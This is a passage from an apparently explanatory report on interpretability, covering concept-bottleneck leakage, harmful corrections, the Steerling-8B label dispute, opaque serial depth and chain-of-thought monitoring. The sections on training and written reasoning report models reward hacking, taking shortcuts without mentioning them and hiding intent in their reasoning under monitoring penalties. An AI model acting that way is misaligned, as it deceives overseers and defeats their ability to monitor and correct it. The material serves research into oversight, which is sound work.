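In the ladder example, leakage prevented a collision. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is useful more generally, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and people will not use it. On CUB with only 22 concepts, a model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concept scores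 were about as accurate as the restricted model's.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part contains whatever the named concepts miss and the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers given after every named concept has been set to its true value. With this loss, models that had barely responded to corrections became more accurate as people's labels replaced the models' concept scores.

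He also compared which inputs mattered most to the two models' answers. For each species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights in the leaky model belonged to the same concepts as in the strict one. Two strict models trained from different starting points agreed on about 4.5. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that they decide the answer, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

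Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer the strict model, since it explains no more and gets more answers wrong. But an overseer can see what the strict model will miss. Anyone who reads the robot's two concepts can tell that it will not stop for a ladder. The leaky robot might stop for ladders but not for trolleys, and nobody could tell that from the formula. If the extra information is necessary, it is better to keep it in a separate channel and report how much that channel contributes than to mix it into a score named "person".

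Training can also reduce leakage without discarding all the extra information. Moreau and colleagues add a version of their leakage formula to the training loss and report much less leakage with little loss of accuracy. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' design, an expert specifies which concepts may affect which answers, and the network has no other connections between them. A separate channel carries information that the concepts don't capture, and training discourages the model from relying on it too heavily.

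### Corrections that make the answer worse

A person who corrects a concept expects the answer to improve or stay the same. Yet even without leakage, correcting one mistake can expose another. Suppose a worker is standing in the aisle on a dry floor, and the camera gets both concepts wrong:

| Scores given to the formula | Person | Wet floor | Wait score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the camera | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Wait |
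| Only "wet floor" corrected | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | Drive |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 3 | Wait |

The two errors had cancelled out, so if a supervisor truthfully reports that the floor is dry and does nothing else, the robot heads towards the worker.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies how often corrections do harm. It proves that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if one of the two conditions for benign leakage holds exactly and the other almost exactly. A model's final step learns to combine the unnamed units with the scores the model usually produces, including mistaken ones. A correction changes a score but not the unnamed units, which can create a combination the final step was never trained on.

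They then trained models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss worked as intended once all 50 concepts were correct, with an average error slightly lower than before any corrections. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was higher at some point than it had been with no corrections. Few people would check 50 concepts for every image, so the error after only some corrections is what matters in practice.

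Verghese and colleagues also tested a new loss that penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases its error. Combined with the earlier loss, it cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase by 93%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was usually very small. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what determines the species, so a longer list should make corrections safer and explanations more complete.

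### The dispute over Steerling-8B's labels

These questions apply on a much larger scale to Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with 33,732 named concepts. In a forum post about the release, a reader objected that the company had trained the model's internal activations to match its labels. This could make the model appear interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. AI safety researchers often warn against training a model on the output of the tool they use to inspect it, because the model may learn to make the tool give the desired output.

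Removing a named concept changes a token's score by a known amount, so the objection is too strong if taken literally. But the change could be small compared with the contributions of the unnamed concepts, or the concept could encode more than its name suggests. Guide Labs acknowledges the second risk with the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. That label would be incomplete, even though the concept's contribution to the score would still be calculated correctly.

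Guide Labs also acknowledges that training the model to predict text can push concept scores to encode more than their labels. Its main defence is to use correct labels early in training. The loss that penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts detects only linear relationships, and it does not stop a named concept from encoding extra information. None of the model's losses serves the same purpose as Almudévar and colleagues' penalty.

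Guide Labs' main evidence that the concepts matter comes from steering. In tests published in February 2026, the company strengthened each of 100 concepts while the model continued 20 different prompts. A language model rated how strongly the concept came through in the text, and the average rose from 0.015 to 0.783. The writing kept 84% of its original quality score. These results show that Steerling-8B has learned a direction for each concept that can change the topic of its writing, but not that the concept was responsible for what the model wrote without steering. Researchers can often steer ordinary language models in a similar way, using directions they find after training.

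An outside test was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. Among the cases written by a physician, the model caught 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Oddly, this setting reduced the hazard concepts to zero, which should have made the model miss more hazards. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, so choosing hazard concepts rather than random ones made no detectable difference.

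Guide Labs designed the finished model to use no more than 32 named concepts for each token, so the average activation in its concept layer should be low. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the layer's activations were below 0.01, and suggest that the layer therefore contributes almost nothing. That inference is doubtful, because the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, which is consistent with the limit of 32.

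The task was also a poor test of the labels because Steerling-8B could barely tell hazards from harmless cases. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. If a model can't do a task, there may be no decision process for its concepts to influence. Steerling-8B was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues judged its answers by searching for keywords.

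A fairer experiment would use a task Steerling-8B does well. Researchers would remove the concepts with the largest contributions to an answer, according to the model's own attributions, then remove random concepts with equally large contributions. If the labels are accurate, only the first removal should alter the answer in the way the concepts' names suggest.

### Tests for a particular system

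The warehouse robot's owner could check most of this without understanding the camera network:

| Question | Test | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything bypass the scores? | Predict the robot's action from its displayed scores alone | The predictions are often wrong |
| Do the scores carry extra information? | Replace them with true labels and retrain the formula | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Does "person" track people? | Blur the worker out of the image, then add a ladder to an empty aisle | The score hardly falls, or it rises for the ladder |
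| Do the symbols have the right meanings? | Compare the stored beliefs with labelled images | The actions are right but the beliefs are wrong |
| Are corrections safe? | Correct concepts one at a time in many orders, and compare with random changes | Decisions get worse, or random changes help as much |

The second test can indicate a problem where there is none, because a score between 0 and 1 may reflect real uncertainty that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The third test is the most direct because it changes only what the concept is supposed to describe.

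All but the first need labels for individual images, or at least someone to say what each image contains. If the owner labelled whole aisles as "usually busy" or "usually empty", they would repeat the mistake in the bird benchmark, and a camera network that had only learned to recognise the aisle would pass. The test images should also include combinations that were rare in training, such as a worker carrying a ladder, because swapped or mixed meanings can go unnoticed until two things that are usually seen separately appear together.

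## Does written reasoning carry the decision?

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Developers train models to reason in text because this makes them better at hard problems, and the text only has to help the model reach a good answer. Nobody designed it as a reason structure, though it can look like the most readable one. Architecture partly determines how much the answer depends on the text, since most language models can't reason at length without writing.

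### Why a transformer has to write things down

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer chooses each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layers below, and it starts again at the bottom for the next token. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but only the token just written passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

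This limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it writes something. Imagine a trail of 50,000 notes in a warehouse, each giving the location of the next. Nobody can skip ahead, because only the previous note reveals where to look. If following one note takes one layer, a model with 50 layers can follow 50 notes and must then write down where it has got to. A latent-reasoning model avoids this limit by feeding the top layer's numbers straight back into the bottom layer. After 1,000 passes, both models reach the end of the trail:

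| | Text between passes | Latent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in one pass | 50 | 50 |
| Passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notes followed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Longest stretch with nothing to read | 50 layers | 50,000 layers |

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call the quantity in the last row opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through something people can read.

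They break the network down into simple operations that take at most two numbers each, rather than counting layers, because one layer can involve far more sequential work than another. Adding 1,024 numbers then takes ten levels. The first level adds them in pairs, the second adds the 512 results in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network is the number of levels in the shallowest arrangement of operations that computes the same function. They exclude unreasonably large arrangements, since a table of answers to every possible input would be very shallow. Finally, they mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens, and take the longest path from one marked point to the next.

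Finding the shallowest arrangement is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For four of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds 20.

In latent reasoning, the depth of unreadable computation is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a model stored its internal numbers and reused them in later sessions, that depth would have no fixed limit, because each session could build on unreadable work from the one before.

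### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable, as Google's DiffusionGemma shows. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on to the next the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds on the depth. If people can't read the blends, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they can, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The first figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

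To find out which figure was more realistic, Engels and colleagues cut each blend down to the few tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one. This is good evidence that the blends contain little beyond what can be read from these tokens.

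It is weaker evidence that people can follow the reasoning. Every token in the block can change at each revision, and later words can influence earlier ones, so someone could read all the drafts and still not know how the model got from one draft to the next. Even so, DiffusionGemma's text was about as useful as Gemma 4's for predicting properties of the model's behaviour.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published a version of the measure with such a rule. It counts an output as readable under three conditions:

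- The model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand.
- Developers have not added outputs that lack such a meaning, such as blends of tokens or invented symbols.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma's blends are unreadable and its depth is high. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that researchers will be able to interpret such states as well in larger models. For DiffusionGemma, the experiments are better evidence than a general rule. But a developer deciding what to build next can't experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet, and Engels and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other designs.

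For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 32,768 tokens, the depth is 50 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 4,000. A latent loop of 1,000 passes would raise it to 4 million. None of the open-weight models that reason in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary scaling to double it only every three to four years.

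Figures from the two versions aren't comparable. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Redwood's bound is 1,954 rather than 4,490, partly because its definition lets a single operation do more. The measure can also be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 of the measured depth comes from repeatedly rescaling small sets of 16 numbers, which can't amount to dangerous reasoning. A model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish keeps its low score, because the rule is based on how developers built the model, not on what it ends up writing.

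### How much models do without writing

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it could do unseen, but the model may do less than that limit allows. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how well models perform without written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning. They then compared each model's success with the time people typically need for the same questions. Some of these times were measured, and a language model estimated the rest.

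GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. Time horizons measured this way had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues thought a three-minute horizon might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looked like a test, but probably not to plan a long deception. Their central forecast was a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028.

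OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has probably passed that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at around 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. One of the tests resembles the trail of notes, with up to ten lookups in a row. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these questions right, and Astra got all of them.

The estimate is rough because the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which gave little information about where it starts to fail. The evaluators therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the main estimate from 150 minutes to 19 minutes. That estimate also requires only a 50% success rate, which is a low standard. For 80% success, the same calculation gives a horizon of about a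 minute and a half.

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions media reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Its time horizon seems to have grown more, at least fivefold if the 15-to-40-minute range is right. Depth and human minutes are different units, but a modest increase in depth may allow a large increase in unwritten reasoning.

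OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible and informative.

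### Necessary text that leaves out a reason

If a model could have answered without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought may only justify an answer it had already reached. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this explained the known cases of misleading reasoning, and that the text becomes informative once a model can't do the task without it. In 2026, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found that monitoring the text can fail even then (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*).

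One study gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten conditions. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the study used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. It then sampled many answers both from the full record and from the record with one fact removed, such as the patient's sex.

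Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least a fifth of its correct diagnoses must then owe something to that fact:

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

Among cases where removing the fact had a clear effect, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". A chain of thought that reported the main influences would have mentioned each fact at least that often, but the model's text almost never mentioned either one.

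The experiment also showed that a fact can matter more to the diagnosis than the chain of thought suggests. A second language model read each chain of thought and labelled every fact as absent, merely mentioned, or used in the reasoning. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own 93% to 95% of the time, so labelling errors alone don't explain the mismatch. A careful reader would have judged the patient's sex unimportant, yet removing it changed the diagnosis. Whether a fact is mentioned is also a poor guide to its importance, since models often restate the whole record at the start and then use only part of it.

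The fact may have influenced the model only when it gave the answer, and not while it wrote the reasoning. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which it had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the sex to the record while keeping the reasoning, and the model's internal numbers for it, fixed. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect, and by about 14% in the same test with the thyroxine entry.

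So most of the influence passed through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. The diagnosis depended on the text, but the text was an incomplete account of the reasons. Similarly, a hiring model might need to write several paragraphs to rank April, and each paragraph might affect her rank, but her race might still have influenced what the model wrote in all of them.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that written reasoning becomes more reliable when the influence itself takes many consecutive steps to work out. If they are right, a chain of thought would be more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a slight bias. They haven't tested this, and their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. Their measure also detects only omissions, so a model that called every fact in the record influential would get a perfect score.

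### How training changes the text

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often learn to score well through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. To discourage this, OpenAI tried penalising reasoning that discussed a shortcut in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light use of the penalty made models more capable and better aligned, but that when it was applied too heavily, they kept taking shortcuts and hid their intent.

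Google later produced a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

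| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second row reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, even though the penalty seemed to be working judging by the first row alone. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model therefore still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but apparently wrote much less about them. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

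Written reasoning may not stay informative even if training leaves it alone. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with scores that depended only on the final output but rewarded the wrong thing. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the score rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for a fair comparison of two responses, and the score rewarded favouring the one from Google's Gemini. A third task rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others.

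The models learned to do what earned the reward, at least 93% of the time in the first two tasks and 59% in the third. Their reasoning mostly still discussed the task described in the prompt. A model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. Nobody had penalised the models for admitting what they were doing. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models tend to reason about what is in the prompt, and the real reward was not in it.

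Training for brevity can also remove useful information from written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for reaching correct answers with less text. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 rounds of training. The drop is small, but the steps that the model can do without writing may be the ones an overseer needs to see.

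### Training for more informative text

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to put the missing information into the prompt. They collected answers with high and low scores from the training run and asked a language model to guess what the scoring rewarded. They kept the guess that most improved an untrained model's score, then added it to the prompts during training. The person running this procedure does not need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

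Afterwards, the models often described the reward openly. One coding model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." An overseer's ability to detect the problem from the text rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The training still rewarded the wrong behaviour, so developers have to fix the bad reward that this method exposes.

Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows it. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with an answer. A program then calculates how likely the model would be to give a particular answer after each of them. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is:

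log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all the reasoning)

In the warehouse example, the robot waits with probability 0.9 after the chain of thought that describes a possible person, and 0.1 after the one that describes a stack of boxes. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first chain of thought is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the robot waited with probability 0.9 after either one, the reward would be zero, because the text would make no difference.

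A model could learn a private code in which "boxes" led it to wait. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues also penalise the model if the answers that follow a given text drift too far from those the original model would have given. They focus training on the least informative chains of thought, and use no feedback from an overseer that the model could learn to please.

When they applied this to the model trained for brevity, it recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in text. It recovered 42% on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics, though the model had not trained on either. They also applied it to a smaller model that had learned to conceal shortcuts in its code. An overseer reading that model's reasoning then caught 37% of the shortcuts, up from 1%, with only slightly more false alarms.

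These gains are in how well the text predicts the answer, which is close to dependence. They may do less for completeness, because rewarding a stronger link between the text and the answer does not necessarily make the model report what shaped the text. In the thyroid experiment, for example, the reasoning could lead clearly to one diagnosis, and so earn a high reward, without mentioning the patient's sex.

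## What inspectable structure costs in capability

A reason structure can make a system less accurate, require more compute, narrow the range of tasks it can do, or add human labour. Suppose the warehouse's owner trains the two-concept robot and an opaque network for the same time on the same computers. If the robot makes more mistakes, it is less accurate at equal compute. If longer training would close the gap, the owner can also measure the loss as the extra compute needed for equal accuracy. But no amount of training would give the robot a proper reason to stop for a ladder, because it has no concept for one. The owner could add that concept by paying people to label ladders in thousands of images, which would widen the robot's range but add human labour.

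Structure can also improve capability, as a planner did for GPT-5.4 in La Malfa and colleagues' logistics tasks.

### The argument from many equally good models

Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models depends on the claim that they can often match opaque ones. The argument starts from the observation that data rarely single out one best model. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible:

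error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably includes a model that people can read, and a developer who settles for an opaque one may not have looked hard enough. Guide Labs cites research showing that these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures. That research does not support the claim that they probably include a readable model, since the networks in a large set could all work differently and all be unreadable.

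The argument works well for tables of records. Rudin gives a model with three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score, on records from Broward County, Florida. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that no record contains, so a more complicated model can add little accuracy.

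Additive models can capture more detail than a short list of rules and still be readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trace this family back to a simple formula:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the result. The formula fails when inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The opaque robot's score for waiting was 10 with neither a shape nor movement, 40 with only a shape, 20 with only movement and 90 with both. An additive model that matches the first three scores gives 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 when both are present. Later versions add a term for each pair of inputs, which would supply the missing 40.

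A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, few enough for a person to check. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs and more than 11 billion pairs, and a single pixel means nothing on its own. The right answer also depends less on chance with images. An expert can identify most birds from a clear photograph, so a very accurate model is possible, but no short rule about pixels would come close to its accuracy. The Rashomon set for such a task may therefore contain many networks but no list of rules.

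For images, Rudin proposes networks with a readable part, such as a layer that compares regions of a picture with stored examples. Such a network is less readable than a model made of three rules. Rudin also accepts that readable models can take more computation and expert knowledge to build, even when they are as accurate as other models.

Simple additive models were never powerful enough for most language tasks. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes newer designs as competitive but lists a trade-off for every family it covers. For example, aligning a model's internal units with human concepts may limit what the model can express or require extra labels.

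### Accuracy from the wrong concepts

Early results suggested that concept bottlenecks lose little accuracy. Koh and colleagues' x-ray models made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network. The ordinary network identified bird species with 82.5% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a jointly trained bottleneck and 76% for an independently trained one. The loss was therefore larger when training kept the concepts closer to their named meanings. Leakage probably contributed even to the 76%, so that figure may overstate how well the design performs.

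Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured this trade-off more directly. They compared two ways of scoring concepts, one using CLIP, a vision-language model, and the other using a small predictor trained on human labels for each image. They combined each with several methods, some stricter than others, for switching off most of the concepts in an image, then checked how many of the remaining concepts the human labels confirmed.

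| Images | Concept scores | Selection | Concepts left on | Correct concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | CLIP | Lenient | About 51 of 312 | 15.3% | 83.2% |
| Birds | Trained on labels | Lenient | About 49 of 312 | 33.9% | 80.0% |
| Birds | Trained on labels | Strict | About 11 of 312 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Scenes | CLIP | Lenient | About 45 of 102 | 10.4% | 65.1% |
| Scenes | Trained on labels | Lenient | About 20 of 102 | 27.0% | 59.7% |
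| Scenes | Trained on labels | Strict | About 13 of 102 | 34.5% | 56.4% |

In both sets of images, the model with the most wrong concepts was the most accurate. For a typical bird, it displayed about 51 attributes, of which roughly 8 were right. CLIP's scores were hardly better than guesses about the attributes they were named after, reaching 0.565 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The predictor trained on labels reached 0.859. The final step could still use CLIP's scores to recognise species, because a score named after a wing colour can help tell birds apart without measuring wing colour.

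The models with more accurate concepts were 5.7 percentage points less accurate at classifying birds and 8.7 points less accurate at classifying scenes. These figures are rough. The human labels contain mistakes, so some concepts marked wrong may have been right. Panousis and Marcos also chose each model's settings to balance classification accuracy against having few, correct concepts, so each model might have classified more accurately with other settings. Still, a bottleneck model that matches an ordinary network has avoided the tradeoff only if its concepts are correct, and many published comparisons report only classification accuracy.

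### What Steerling-8B gave up

In its own study, Guide Labs mainly used loss to measure how much its concept layer reduces a language model's capability, because no single accuracy figure covers all of a language model's uses. Lower loss is better because it means the model gave more probability to the text that actually came next.

The layer adds little to Steerling-8B's size or computation. It accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters, compared with 89% in a model whose main network has only 10 million parameters. By Guide Labs' formula, it adds about 3% to the computation for each token. Training on concepts may also make the rest of the model worse at predicting text, but that effect is harder to measure.

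To estimate it, Guide Labs trained two kinds of model, one that writes a token at a time and one that fills in blanks, each with and without concepts. For every compute budget, the researchers trained four to six sizes of model and estimated the lowest loss that any size could reach. They then fitted a power law:

loss = a × C^(−s)

C is the amount of compute, and s determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. If adding concepts raises the loss by a fraction g, the model needs (1 + g)^(1/s) times as much compute to catch up. Guide Labs describes the gap as small and constant. With the exponents it found for the models without concepts, a gap of a few per cent would already be expensive:

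| Increase in loss | Compute to catch up, token at a time (s = 0.060) | Compute to catch up, filling in blanks (s = 0.053) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |

Ismail and colleagues had earlier called interpretability a "fixed tax". If the gap stays at the same percentage, the tax rate is fixed, but the amount grows with the training budget. At 1.4 times the compute, a developer would pay an extra $40 million on a $100 million training run and $400 million on a $1 billion one.

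The study does not firmly establish that the rate stays constant. Two lines with a constant gap would have the same exponent, but adding concepts changed the exponents:

| Model | Loss exponent s | Growth of best model size with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Token at a time | 0.060 | 0.528 |
| Token at a time, with concepts | 0.070 | 0.621 |
| Filling in blanks | 0.053 | 0.632 |
| Filling in blanks, with concepts | 0.072 | 0.503 |

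Guide Labs says the concept models have higher loss exponents because the full library of concepts overwhelms the smallest models, which makes their losses unusually high and the later improvement look steep. It doesn't claim that the concept models improve faster and will eventually overtake the others, as the exponents would imply if taken literally. The explanation is plausible, but it means that results from the smallest models distort the trend, so we can infer little from it about whether the loss of capability grows in large models. The exponent for model size also rose in one pair and fell in the other, so the effect doesn't look consistent.

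The comparison also covers a narrow range. Guide Labs trained both versions at only three similar budgets, from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of the smaller concept models, and it has no counterpart without concepts.

Guide Labs also says that its small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. By the power law for concept models, that 4% gap corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in compute, an error large enough that it could hide a penalty that grows with scale. Even an accurate forecast of a concept model's loss would not show how far it is behind an opaque model.

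Some of Guide Labs' smaller experiments show more clearly which parts of the structure reduce capability. The researchers trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, the part of the hidden state that no concept explains. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. Continuing to feed in correct concept labels during training, instead of phasing them out, made the concepts match their names much better without measurably reducing capability.

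### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 over seven tests, and the six other models average 57.8. Their averages range from 48.2 for LLaMA 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much compute as Steerling-8B. LLaDA 8B, which like Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blanks, averages 61.8 and used only about twice as much compute.

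Steerling-8B has a higher average score than two of the six models, LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solves 44.4% of them, while LLaMA 2 7B solves 13.1% and DeepSeek 7B solves 17.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, LLaMA 2 7B 54.0 and DeepSeek 7B 54.6. Steerling-8B scored only 14.0% on GSM8K before Guide Labs trained it further on a mixture with more mathematics and code, so its lead probably reflects the choice of training data.

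Other choices hurt the model. Late in the main phase of training, a schedule that hid too much of the text lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its best, though later training repaired this. With so many differences in data and method, the benchmark scores can't isolate how much the concepts reduce capability. They show that a model with a large concept layer can perform roughly like ordinary small models released between 2023 and early 2025.

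The leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of all of these models. Steerling-8B solves 8.0% of a harder set of mathematics problems and 8.5% of a set of short programming exercises. GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, can often answer questions that take people many minutes. Most of that difference comes from scale and years of other improvements, and how much capability a frontier model would lose with a concept layer is still untested.

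Scale may help in some respects. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger concept models learn concepts more reliably and separate them more cleanly, contrary to the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

### Transformers with most connections removed

OpenAI tested a kind of structure that reduces capability far more. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. Because nobody had chosen the concepts in advance, researchers still had to work out what each part did, but they had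 far fewer connections to follow.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, and another recorded which kind it was. At the end of the quotation, a later component used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the kind recorded by the second. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers disabled everything outside such circuits, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits.

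Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that mistake.

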